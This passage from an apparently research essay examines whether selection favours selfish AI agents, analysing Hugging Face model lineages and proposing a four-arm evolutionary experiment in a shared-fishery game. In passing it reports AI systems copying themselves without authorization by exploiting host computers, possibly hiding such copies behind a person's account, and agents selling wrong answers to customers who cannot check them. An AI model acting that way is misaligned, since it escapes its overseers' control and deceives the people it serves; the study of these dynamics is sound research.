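If a customer did need the answers, giving cheap ones would be selfish, and payment for wrong answers would be a suitable measure of that selfishness. Agents in the token market collected an average of 63 units each per round for wrong answers at the start and 90 at the end. Under the same payment rule, agents from the last round of the neutral runs would have collected 33. A customer who checked the answers would probably stop paying for them. Pilgrim and colleagues see more danger in work that customers can't or don't check.

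## Published models and their descendants on Hugging Face

In the market study, the program that copied the agents also recorded their parents. Such records are rare outside simulations. The largest collection of them is on Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists publish AI models for others to download and alter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million of these models and traced their family trees. The data show how traits change from parent models to their derivatives, but not whether selfish models get copied more.

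### How the site records parentage

A developer who publishes a model can name the model it came from in the "base_model" field. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes four kinds of derivative. A fine-tune is the original model after further training, an adapter is a small set of extra weights used with the original, and a quantized model is a compressed copy. A merge combines two or more models, so it lists more than one base model.

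IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and 13 as quantized copies. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own.

The researchers compared each model's licence, task and languages, and the text of its labels and model card (the documentation on its page), none of which is a behaviour.

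### Family resemblance and directed change

Laufer and colleagues measured the resemblance between two models by how much the distinctive terms in their labels overlapped. They sampled pairs from a network of 191,072 links, each between a model and one of its fine-tunes. Relatives were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Random mutation would make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. If each fine-tune changed a random tenth of its parent's labels, two siblings would differ in almost a fifth of them. Siblings instead resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, so they must have changed in similar ways. Part of the similarity may come from the labelling itself, since both siblings carry a tag that names their parent, and the parent has no such tag.

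Individual traits also changed in consistent directions:

| Trait | How often it changed | Usual direction from parent to derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 15% of pairs | From restrictive or commercial to permissive |
| Task | 23% of pairs | Along one sequence, such as from translation to text generation |
| Languages | not comparable | From many languages to few, usually including English |
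| Model card | not comparable | About 5,000 characters shorter, or half the parent's length |

Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products, explain these trends. But a difference between parents and their derivatives belongs to the transmission term. Averaging over parent–derivative pairs gives the right weighting for this term, because a parent with ten derivatives appears in ten pairs. Demand for English may well influence what developers change, but selection would require English-only models to have more derivatives than other models.

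For model cards, the two terms probably have opposite signs. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models, reports that popular models have longer cards, and *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) reports that popular models tend to have more descendants. Models with long cards therefore probably have more descendants, even though the descendants have shorter cards.

### Counting derivatives and scoring selfishness

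To measure selection for selfishness, a researcher would need to know how many derivatives each model has and how parents and derivatives score on a common test, such as the first catch in GovSim's fishery.

The number of descendants a model has depends on what qualifies as a derivative. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct derivatives if quantized copies count and five if they don't. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts only derivatives with more than five downloads and leaves out re-uploads in formats for running models locally.

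Some filters would bias the selection term. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited licences in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Out of 1,922,385 models, they kept the 148,729 with at least one "like", then added back any missing ancestors. That is reasonable for tracing licences, but in a study of selection it would remove unpopular models without descendants and keep equally unpopular ones with descendants.

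Nobody appears to have published selfishness scores for parents and derivatives across many families. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measures a related trait, cooperation, in 25 models from seven providers. Their cooperation rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. But the paper compares providers and model generations, not parents and their derivatives. Several of the models are also closed, so outside developers can't download and fine-tune them, regardless of how the models behave.

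Fine-tuning can change how safely a model behaves, but the direction seems to depend on the model and the training. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, fine-tuning on medical data lowered one Qwen3 model's score from 5.60 to 4.50 and a larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found that the medical model had fewer safety violations in seven of the pairs.

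*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closer to the sampling a selection study needs, because it began with a census of small models ranked by number of derivatives. It then added diverse fine-tunes picked by hand, including deliberately unsafe ones, and evaluated 14 models from two families. That suits a test of safety repairs, but a hand-picked sample can't show which models developers usually copy. Safety scores are also a poor substitute for selfishness scores, since a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still take all the fish from a shared stock.

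Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models inherit the internal basis of a behaviour. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores attention heads, parts of a network that control which earlier words it uses, for truthfulness. Vicuna-7B's pattern of scores largely persisted in versions adapted to handle images, while patterns in unrelated model families had almost no correlation. Selfish dispositions may persist in a similar way, but that would need to be tested.

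A study of a few hundred models is feasible. *LLM DNA* (2025) ran 305 models, each on a single graphics processor, and needed about 20 terabytes of storage. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tunes. A random sample of 300 would include only about four of those 52, so it would be better to test all 52 and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent the whole population.

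Many parents are also raw pretrained models that can't reliably follow instructions. They might fail a fishing game because they get the required format wrong, and that kind of failure isn't evidence of how selfish they are.

### Why selfish models might have more derivatives

Even with good scores, a covariance between selfishness and the number of derivatives could have many causes. Developers often look for a model that is cheap to run, legally easy to reuse, capable or famous. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that the most downloaded text models tend to be small and permissively licensed. Suppose small models overfish more because they are worse at planning. Models that score as more selfish would then tend to have more derivatives, even if every developer chose a model for its size and never looked at its behaviour.

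A regression can control for size and licence, but not for the many details that developers keep secret. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that even publishers of open models often don't disclose the mix of training data. Controlling for popularity can introduce a different error. If developers like a model because it bargains hard, and others copy it because it has many likes, a regression that controls for likes will hide a real effect of selfishness.

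Release date also distorts the selection term, because older models have had more time to accumulate derivatives. Suppose two models came out 24 months ago, score 0.3 for selfishness and have 200 derivatives each. Two others came out six months ago, score 0.5 and have 50 each. All four gain about eight derivatives a month, so selfishness makes no difference to the rate, but the selection term is still −0.06.

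Counting only the derivatives from each model's first six months would fix this example, but in practice newer models also have more potential users from the start because the site keeps growing. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, puts the total at more than three million models by 2026. Researchers should therefore compare models with others from the same few months. The site began recording creation dates in March 2022 and all earlier models carry the date recording began, so these dates can't be used to group the earlier models by age.

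Parents are chosen at random in the market's neutral runs, but no one can rerun Hugging Face that way. A partial substitute is a permutation test that shuffles derivative counts only among models with similar sizes, licences and release dates. If the selection term isn't significant in this test, those three factors and chance are enough to explain it.

### Relatives and missing parents

Chance has a large effect on the average trait among derivatives because a few models have most of the derivatives. The 52 most copied models account for 80 per cent of them. Even if those models had equal shares, chance would typically shift the average by about 0.11 standard deviations, as much as if developers had picked only about 80 parents at random. If the 52 models belonged to a dozen families, and all members of a family had the same score, the typical shift would roughly double.

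Linguists have a similar problem when they compare languages, because Spanish and Italian share features inherited from Latin. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes two remedies. One gives each family its own baseline in the regression, but ignores that some members are more closely related than others. The other uses the whole family tree, including the amount of change along each branch, but can't compare languages from different families. Model researchers could use both, with family baselines for comparisons across Hugging Face and trees for comparisons within one large family.

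The accuracy of a model family tree depends on its parent links. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that roughly 60 per cent of about 800,000 models had no model card or an uninformative one. Many of the other cards named the original ancestor instead of the immediate parent. The researchers estimated that fewer than 165,000 models, or about a fifth, had a card that identified the actual parent.

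Naming the ancestor can reverse the sign of the selection term. Suppose a base model scores 0.2 for selfishness and its fine-tune scores 0.6. Developers make ten derivatives of the fine-tune, all of which also score 0.6, and none of the base model. Leaving the two parents themselves out of the next generation, the Price equation gives:

| Parent named on the ten cards | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
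|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tune (correct) | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| The base model (wrong) | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

With the wrong parent, developers seem to prefer the less selfish model and then make every copy greedier.

Researchers can recover some missing links by comparing models' weights. *LLM DNA* instead builds its family tree from the models' behaviour, which can reveal undocumented relationships. But such a tree would be a bad basis for testing whether behaviour is heritable, because it already places models that behave alike close together.

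Models can also inherit behaviour without inheriting weights. Developers often train one model on another model's output, as Gilestro describes, and the base_model field doesn't record which model produced that output. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when innovations pass freely between lineages. At a minimum, a researcher who relies on the base_model field would attribute some inherited selfishness to the wrong parent model.

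### Breeding by developers

If the more selfish models still had more derivatives after all these corrections, that would be selection in the sense used here. It would be the breeder scenario, because people choose which published models to copy. A model on Hugging Face can't use the fish it catches in a test to produce derivatives, whereas the greedy agent in the food example could use the food it took to make copies of itself.

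Boudry and Friederich recall Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which breeders deliberately choose a trait, and unconscious selection, in which their choices change the breed unintentionally. A developer who wants a ruthless negotiator might deliberately pick a selfish model. Another might pick the model with the best score on a business benchmark and unintentionally get a selfish one. Both choices add to the same covariance, but a warning about selfishness on the model's page might stop only the second developer.

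Competition among autonomous agents would require the models, or agents running on them, to influence their own copying. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. Such copies wouldn't normally appear in Hugging Face's family trees. If an agent published a derivative through a person's account, the public record could look the same as if the person had published it.

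Records of who chose each copy would help tell these cases apart. They should state whether a person or an agent started the copying, who approved it, which other models were available, and what information the chooser had about them.

Comparing the models developers chose with the ones they rejected is especially useful. Suppose developers made 1,000 choices between two models of the same size and licence, and picked the more selfish one 600 times. If selfishness made no difference, they would have picked it about 500 times, give or take 16. Both models were available when the developer chose, so release date can't distort this comparison the way it can distort a total count. Differences in capability still could, so the developers' reasons and test results matter too.

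### What lineage records would add

The July 2026 letter by Rana and Singh proposes that regulators require lineage records from developers of "high-impact agentic systems". The records would cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment configurations. They would describe an agent's lineage much better than a single base_model field, since two agents with identical weights can behave very differently if one has inherited a prompt that encourages greed or a memory of successful cheating.

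The records would supply some parts of the measurement:

| What the measurement needs | Hugging Face now | Proposed lineage records |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy's parents | Optional, declared by the uploader | Yes |
| Number of descendants | Public derivatives with a recorded parent | Yes, if failed and retired versions stay in the records |
| Inherited material | Mostly weights | Also prompts, memories and tools |
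| Selfishness scores | No | No, but researchers could test saved versions |
| Who chose the parent, and from which options | No, only the uploader's account | Not specified |

Saved versions would be the biggest improvement, because a researcher could give parent and offspring the same test, then swap only their prompts or only their memories to find out which part the selfishness comes from. The records would have to contain the prompts and memories themselves, or secure copies, not just their names and dates. Memories may contain users' private information, so outside researchers would probably need to run such tests on the developer's systems.

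Rana and Singh also want developers to assess whether a system can create copies autonomously, pass on changes, generate variation, face selection pressures and act on outside computers or institutions. Like Lewontin's conditions, those five properties don't determine which traits evolution favours. Researchers would need records of how parents were chosen to find that out. Signing agent variants, as the letter calls for, would help with copies made outside the developer's control, because a missing or invalid signature would at least show that the recorded family tree was incomplete.

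## An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study has all the controls needed to separate selection from dispositions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* has neutral runs, but its agents cannot harm anyone. In Willis and colleagues' study, users can harm each other by overusing a shared resource, but they draw their programs from fixed sets, so no new kind of greed can appear. New kinds can appear in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, but that study had no populations with randomly chosen parents. Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed here, which would combine these features.

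### A lake shared by eight agents

The game adapts Willis and colleagues' common pool game. For 20 rounds, *n* agents share a lake that holds up to *K* units of fish. In each round, each agent takes any fraction *x* of its equal share of the stock *S*, so it catches *xS*/*n*. If *R* units remain, the next round starts with *R* + 2*R*(1 − *R*/*K*) units, up to *K*. When everyone takes half a share from a full lake, the fish grow back completely.

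The selfishness score is an agent's average *x*. A score of 0.5 sustains the lake, and 1 is the maximum. The average excludes the last round, because nobody can use the fish left after it.

Group size determines whether taking more benefits the agent, and so counts as selfish. The table gives an agent's total catch from a lake that holds 4 units per agent, if it always takes half its share or always takes all of it. The other agents also follow one of these two rules.

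| Neighbours that take all | Group of 4, takes half | Group of 4, takes all | Group of 8, takes half | Group of 8, takes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 40.0 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 33.7 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

In a group of eight, an agent always catches more by taking everything, including when four to seven of its neighbours are greedy. In a group of four, an agent with one greedy neighbour loses almost half its catch by becoming greedy too. Groups of eight are therefore a better test of selfishness.

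Each generation has 64 agents, all running on the same model. An agent reads its own prompt and the rules, then writes a program that plays four games in randomly drawn groups. Its payoff is its total catch.

Researchers should rank payoffs across all 64 agents, because ranking them only within their own group would favour selfishness from the start. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool. If the pool misses its target, everyone may lose the units they have left. Whoever contributes less than the rest of the group can expect to end up with more than they do.

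When the simulated population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. With a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups chosen by selection reached the target in 47 per cent of games, while groups of randomly picked models reached it in 76 per cent. In a population of 30 with randomly drawn groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

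### Four ways of choosing parents

After each generation's games, 32 agents leave two offspring each, and all 64 parents and non-parents leave the population. Every offspring therefore has one parent, and generations never overlap. The four arms of the experiment differ in who reproduces and what the offspring inherit:

- **Arm A:** The 32 agents with the highest payoffs reproduce. The model rewrites each parent's prompt for its offspring.
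- **Arm B:** A lottery picks the 32 parents. Everything else is the same as in arm A.
- **Arm C:** The 32 agents with the highest payoffs reproduce, but their offspring don't inherit their prompts. Each new generation receives the founders' 64 prompts, dealt out at random.
- **Arm D:** The 32 agents with the lowest payoffs reproduce. Everything else is the same as in arm A.

Biologists often use arms like A, B and D. In *Fruit‐Penetrating Ability is Associated With the Number of Modified Lateral Bristles*, researchers bred fruit flies from the 20 females with the most bristles of a certain type, the 20 with the fewest, or 20 chosen at random. In *Artificial Selection of Early Emerging Helpers in the Cooperatively Breeding Ambrosia Beetle*, researchers bred social beetles from either the first seven females to leave a nest or seven random ones. Both teams selected parents by the trait itself,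 but the program here selects them by payoff because the question is whether high payoffs favour selfishness.

Arm C has a precedent in Wilhelm Johannsen's research on pure lines of plants, published in 1903. *Digitalizing breeding in plants* explains that plants in a pure line differ mainly because of their environment, so selecting particular ones to breed from has no effect. In arm C the prompts do differ, but parents can't pass the differences on.

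The experiment has ten blocks, each with one run per arm. The four runs in a block last 20 generations and start with the same 64 founders, which differ from block to block.

In every arm, the lake's capacity shrinks by 2 per cent per generation. Capacity only sets the scale of the catches, so this doesn't change which behaviour is most successful. But agents may react to a smaller lake by taking a larger share of it, which the experiment should be able to detect.

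The four arms should run at the same time, in case the model's provider changes something during the experiment. Teotónio, Estes and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, describe how Emile Maupas let worms fertilize themselves for nearly 50 generations to see whether the population would die out. It did, but because of a spike in temperature rather than self-fertilization.

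The prompts explain the game without mentioning reproduction or giving the agent a goal. In Huynh and colleagues' game, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 18 units even when there was no risk of loss and contributing was pointless. When the prompt added that only its own payoff mattered, it contributed 0.3. A similar sentence in this experiment's prompts could make all the founders so greedy that selection would have little room to increase greed further.

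### What each explanation predicts

For the common test, each saved prompt is used to write four new programs for a full-sized lake. These programs then play with scripted neighbours. Every program must face the same set of neighbours, because Huynh and colleagues found that the type of scripted partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for four of their five models. The neighbours should include restrained ones, greedy ones, and ones that copy the group.

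| Explanation | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Arm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for selfishness | Rises above B | Flat | Flat | Falls below B |
| Mutation bias towards selfishness | Rises | Rises like A | Flat | Rises like A |
| Response to circumstances | Rises in games, flat in the common test | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
| Fixed disposition | High in founders, then flat | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
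| Drift | Rises in some runs, falls in others | Same as A | Flat | Same as A |

Except where the table mentions games, these are predictions for the common test.

Arm D need not mirror arm A. The title of one fish-breeding study, *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, describes such a result. Mutation bias is one possible reason. Teotónio and colleagues report that a mutational bias towards small bodies can explain how worms responded to selection for large and small size. If scores in D do not fall while those in A rise above B, selection is still the best explanation for A, but the researchers should look for what is keeping scores in D up.

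### When several causes act together

Real results will probably combine several rows of the table. For example, if founders already score 0.7, and arm A then rises to 0.9 while arm B stays at 0.7, the initial score reflects a disposition and the rise reflects selection. If A stays flat while B falls, selection and rewriting are cancelling each other out in A, as in the balance Frank describes.

Selection can also change direction as greed becomes more common, as in the earlier example of agents that met in pairs. In groups of four, it changes direction twice. If agents take either half their share or all of it, greedy agents earn more on average than the others when they are less than about 16 per cent of the population, less between 16 and 86 per cent, and more again above 86 per cent. If reproduction follows average payoff, a population that starts with 5 or 50 per cent greedy agents will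 end up near 16 per cent, but one that starts with 90 per cent will become entirely greedy.

When 16 per cent of agents are greedy, the average selection term is zero even though selection is keeping the population at that level. Researchers can detect this by adding runs of arm A that start with few greedy agents, many greedy agents or mostly greedy agents. If the runs that start with few and with many greedy agents move towards the same mixture, selection depends on how common greed is. However, programs that react to their neighbours could produce a similar pattern in groups of eight.

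A result from random groups of eight may not hold for agents that always deal with the same partners. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* evolved prompts for 50 GPT-4o agents over 100 generations and found that the stability of cooperation depended heavily on the network connecting them.

### What to record and how to analyse it

For every agent, including those that leave no offspring, the log should contain:

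- its run, arm, generation and parent
- its full prompt, the rules it read and the program it wrote
- the model version, sampling settings and random seed
- its groups, and every catch in every round
- its total payoff and number of offspring
- its scores on the common test and on a test of ability

The researchers should choose the main comparison before the first run. The best choice is arm A minus arm B in generation 20, on the common test. The analysis then goes from the simplest explanations to the more complicated ones:

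1. Check arm C. Its prompts never change, so its common-test average should be flat. If it isn't, the model or the test has changed.
2. Score the founders to measure their disposition.
3. Compare the change in the games with the change in the common test. The difference is the response to circumstances.
4. Look at arm B. An average change across runs suggests mutation bias, and the spread between runs shows the size of drift.
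5. Within each block, subtract B's final score from A's and from D's. These gaps measure the effect of choosing parents by payoff.
6. Calculate the Price terms for each generation of arm A, with a permutation test, to check that greedier agents really did leave more offspring.

*Correlated evolution in parental care in females but not males* plots each selected line's mating rate as a deviation from the matching control line, much as in step 5. This removes changes that affected both lines.

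### Estimating heritability from parents and offspring

Heritability is the fraction of the differences between parents that reappears, on average, in their offspring. To estimate it, a researcher plots each offspring's common-test score against its parent's, fits a straight line and takes its slope. If the slope is 0.45, parents that score 0.20 above the mean have offspring that score, on average, 0.09 above it.

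With one parent, the slope equals the heritability. In species with two parents, a regression on only one of them gives half the heritability, as *Heritability of plumage colour morph variation in a wild population* notes in a study of magpies. HIV is a closer comparison, because a patient usually catches the virus from one other person. *High Heritability Is Compatible with the Broad Distribution* (Bonhoeffer, Fraser and Leventhal, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of pairs in which one patient infected the other. It estimated the heritability of the amount of virus in the blood at 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 46).

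Arm B gives the cleanest estimate because its parents are a random sample. In arm A, an agent's payoff reflects some greed that its test score misses, so choosing parents by payoff can distort the regression line. Arm C is a check because its slope should be about zero. *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait* also uses a mixed model, which estimates how much of total variation lies between groups of related cases. Researchers could apply the same model to families of agents.

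The slope is too high if what a parent passes on depends on the parent's surroundings. This happened in the simulated epidemics of *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load*. It could happen here if the rewriting model read the parent's game record, because parents with greedy neighbours might then have greedier offspring. The rewriting model should therefore see only the prompt.

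A slope of 0.45 could mean that the test is noisy, so the scores understate how faithfully greed is copied, or that each rewrite pulls prompts back towards a typical level of greed. Regressing agents' scores on their grandparents' scores distinguishes the two. The slope is still 0.45 if the test is noisy and copying is faithful, but it falls to 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, if rewriting pulls prompts back. In the second case, selection can raise greed only up to a point, and most of the increase will disappear within a few generations if selection stops.

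### What ten blocks can detect

As in the market study, each run counts as one data point, even though ten runs of arm A produce 640 agents in generation 20. Teotónio and colleagues warn that ignoring random differences between replicate populations leads to overstating the amount of data.

The simplest test counts the blocks in which A ends above B. If payoff made no difference to selfishness, each block would be like a coin toss. The probability that all ten go the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The probability is 0.021 for at least nine and 0.11 for at least eight, so the usual 5 per cent threshold allows at most one exception.

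Many biologists can't run as many as ten blocks. *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* used three selected and three control lines of wasps, and argues that drift is unlikely to move every selected line in the same direction relative to the controls. That is reasonable if the changes are large, but if drift is equally likely to move each line either way, all three will move in the same direction one time in four.

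Unlike counting, a paired *t*-test uses the size of the gaps. With ten blocks, it has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap as large as the standard deviation of the gaps across blocks. If scores within a generation have a standard deviation of 0.12, offspring inherit differences in full, and a lottery picks 32 of 64 agents as parents, drift typically moves the average by 0.015 per generation, or about 0.065 over 19 rounds of reproduction. The gap between two such runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The test should usually detect an average gap of 0.09 with ten blocks, but would need 34 to detect a gap half that size as reliably.

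In simulations by Teotónio and colleagues, a change from the ancestors was much easier to detect than a difference from control populations. It would still be better to add blocks than to drop arm B, because researchers who compared generation 20 only with the founders couldn't tell selection from mutation bias. The full experiment, with four test programs for every agent, needs about 290,000 calls to the model, most of them for the common test. Testing only every fifth generation would avoid most of these calls, but the researchers would lose the Price terms and the regressions for the other generations.

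### From raw averages to a verdict

Suppose the ten blocks produce these average scores:

| Arm | Games, generation 1 | Games, generation 20 | Common test, generation 1 | Common test, generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

In the games, selfishness rose in every arm, including C, where nothing could evolve. C's score stayed flat in the common test, so its agents were reacting to the shrinking lake. In arm A, the score rose by 0.23 in the games and 0.16 in the common test, so the remaining 0.07 came from circumstances. That is slightly more than the 0.05 rise in C's game score, perhaps because agents in A also had greedier neighbours.

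Arm B's score rose by 0.06 in the common test. If it rose in nine of the ten runs, drift is an unlikely cause, and rewriting probably made the prompts greedier.

Arm A ended 0.10 above B on average. The gaps in the ten blocks were 0.14, 0.06, 0.11, 0.17, −0.02, 0.09, 0.13, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.09. Nine are positive, so a sign test gives *p* = 0.021. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the gaps, gives 0.004. Arm D ended 0.04 below B on average but was lower in only seven of the ten blocks, which could easily be chance.

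The 0.83 in the last generation of arm A then breaks down as follows:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Sustainable level | 0.50 |
| Founders' disposition, in the common test | +0.08 |
| Difference between games and test in generation 1 | +0.02 |
| Later response to circumstances | +0.07 |
| Rewriting, estimated from arm B | +0.06 |
| Selection, estimated from A minus B | +0.10 |
| **Total** | **0.83** |

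These results would mean that selection made the agents more selfish and accounts for a little under half of the 0.23 rise in the games. The founders were already somewhat selfish. The result for arm D leaves open whether selection could make them much less selfish.

The Price equation's transmission terms can be negative even when rewriting makes prompts greedier. Suppose arm A's selection terms add up to +0.23 on the common test. Since the total change was 0.16, the transmission terms must add up to −0.07. The slope in arm B is 0.45, so offspring inherit only about 0.10 of the 0.23 by which their parents exceeded the average. The other 0.13 is lost in transmission, and the upward push of 0.06 from rewriting only partly offsets this loss. Without arm B and the regression, a researcher could wrongly conclude from the negative transmission terms that mutation is biased toward less greedy prompts.

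### How the experiment could mislead

The selfishness score might be measuring ability. As in GovSim, an agent may overfish because it plans badly, while one that is good at arithmetic may earn more for reasons unrelated to greed. Researchers can check for this by giving each saved prompt its own lake. An agent that overfishes there harms only itself, so it is probably making a mistake. If A's agents take more than B's when sharing a lake but the same amount when alone, poor planning doesn't explain the difference.

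Agents might also guess how the program chooses parents. A capable model that reads about a fishing game with payoffs may suspect that high earners will survive, and play greedily for that reason. All four arms would then start with greedy founders, even though the same model might not be greedy in a setting where it had no such suspicion.

The first-generation test proposed for the donor game can check for this. Researchers would tell some founders that the highest earners reproduce, tell others that the lowest earners do, and tell the rest nothing. If the agents told nothing act like those told that the highest earners reproduce, and those told the opposite take much less, the agents told nothing may have guessed the rule. Researchers can also ask agents about the rule in separate calls that don't affect the game, as Huynh and colleagues did with questions about payoffs. But answers are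 weak evidence about behaviour. Three of the models in that study mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk.

If the founders varied too little, selection would look weaker than it could be. If scores in generation 1 had a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.12, and everything else stayed in proportion, arm A would end less than 0.03 above B. Gurkan and colleagues suggest first testing the rewriting instructions in chains without selection, to find ones that keep producing variety. Researchers could also generate a few hundred founders, score them, and choose 64 that cover a wide range. They should then measure the disposition from the full set, because the chosen 64 would not be typical.

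Twenty generations may also be too few. The biologists who bred fruit flies, wasps and beetles needed only about five to seven generations of selection, but they chose parents by the trait itself. Selecting by payoff is a much less direct way to select for greed, because payoff also depends on luck and on an agent's neighbours. If the gap in the worked example grew at a steady rate, A would be only about 0.02 above B after four rounds of reproduction. Low heritability slows the response further. If the gap is still growing in generation 20, the researchers should continue the runs, using a stopping rule they chose in advance so that they don't stop just because the result looks significant.
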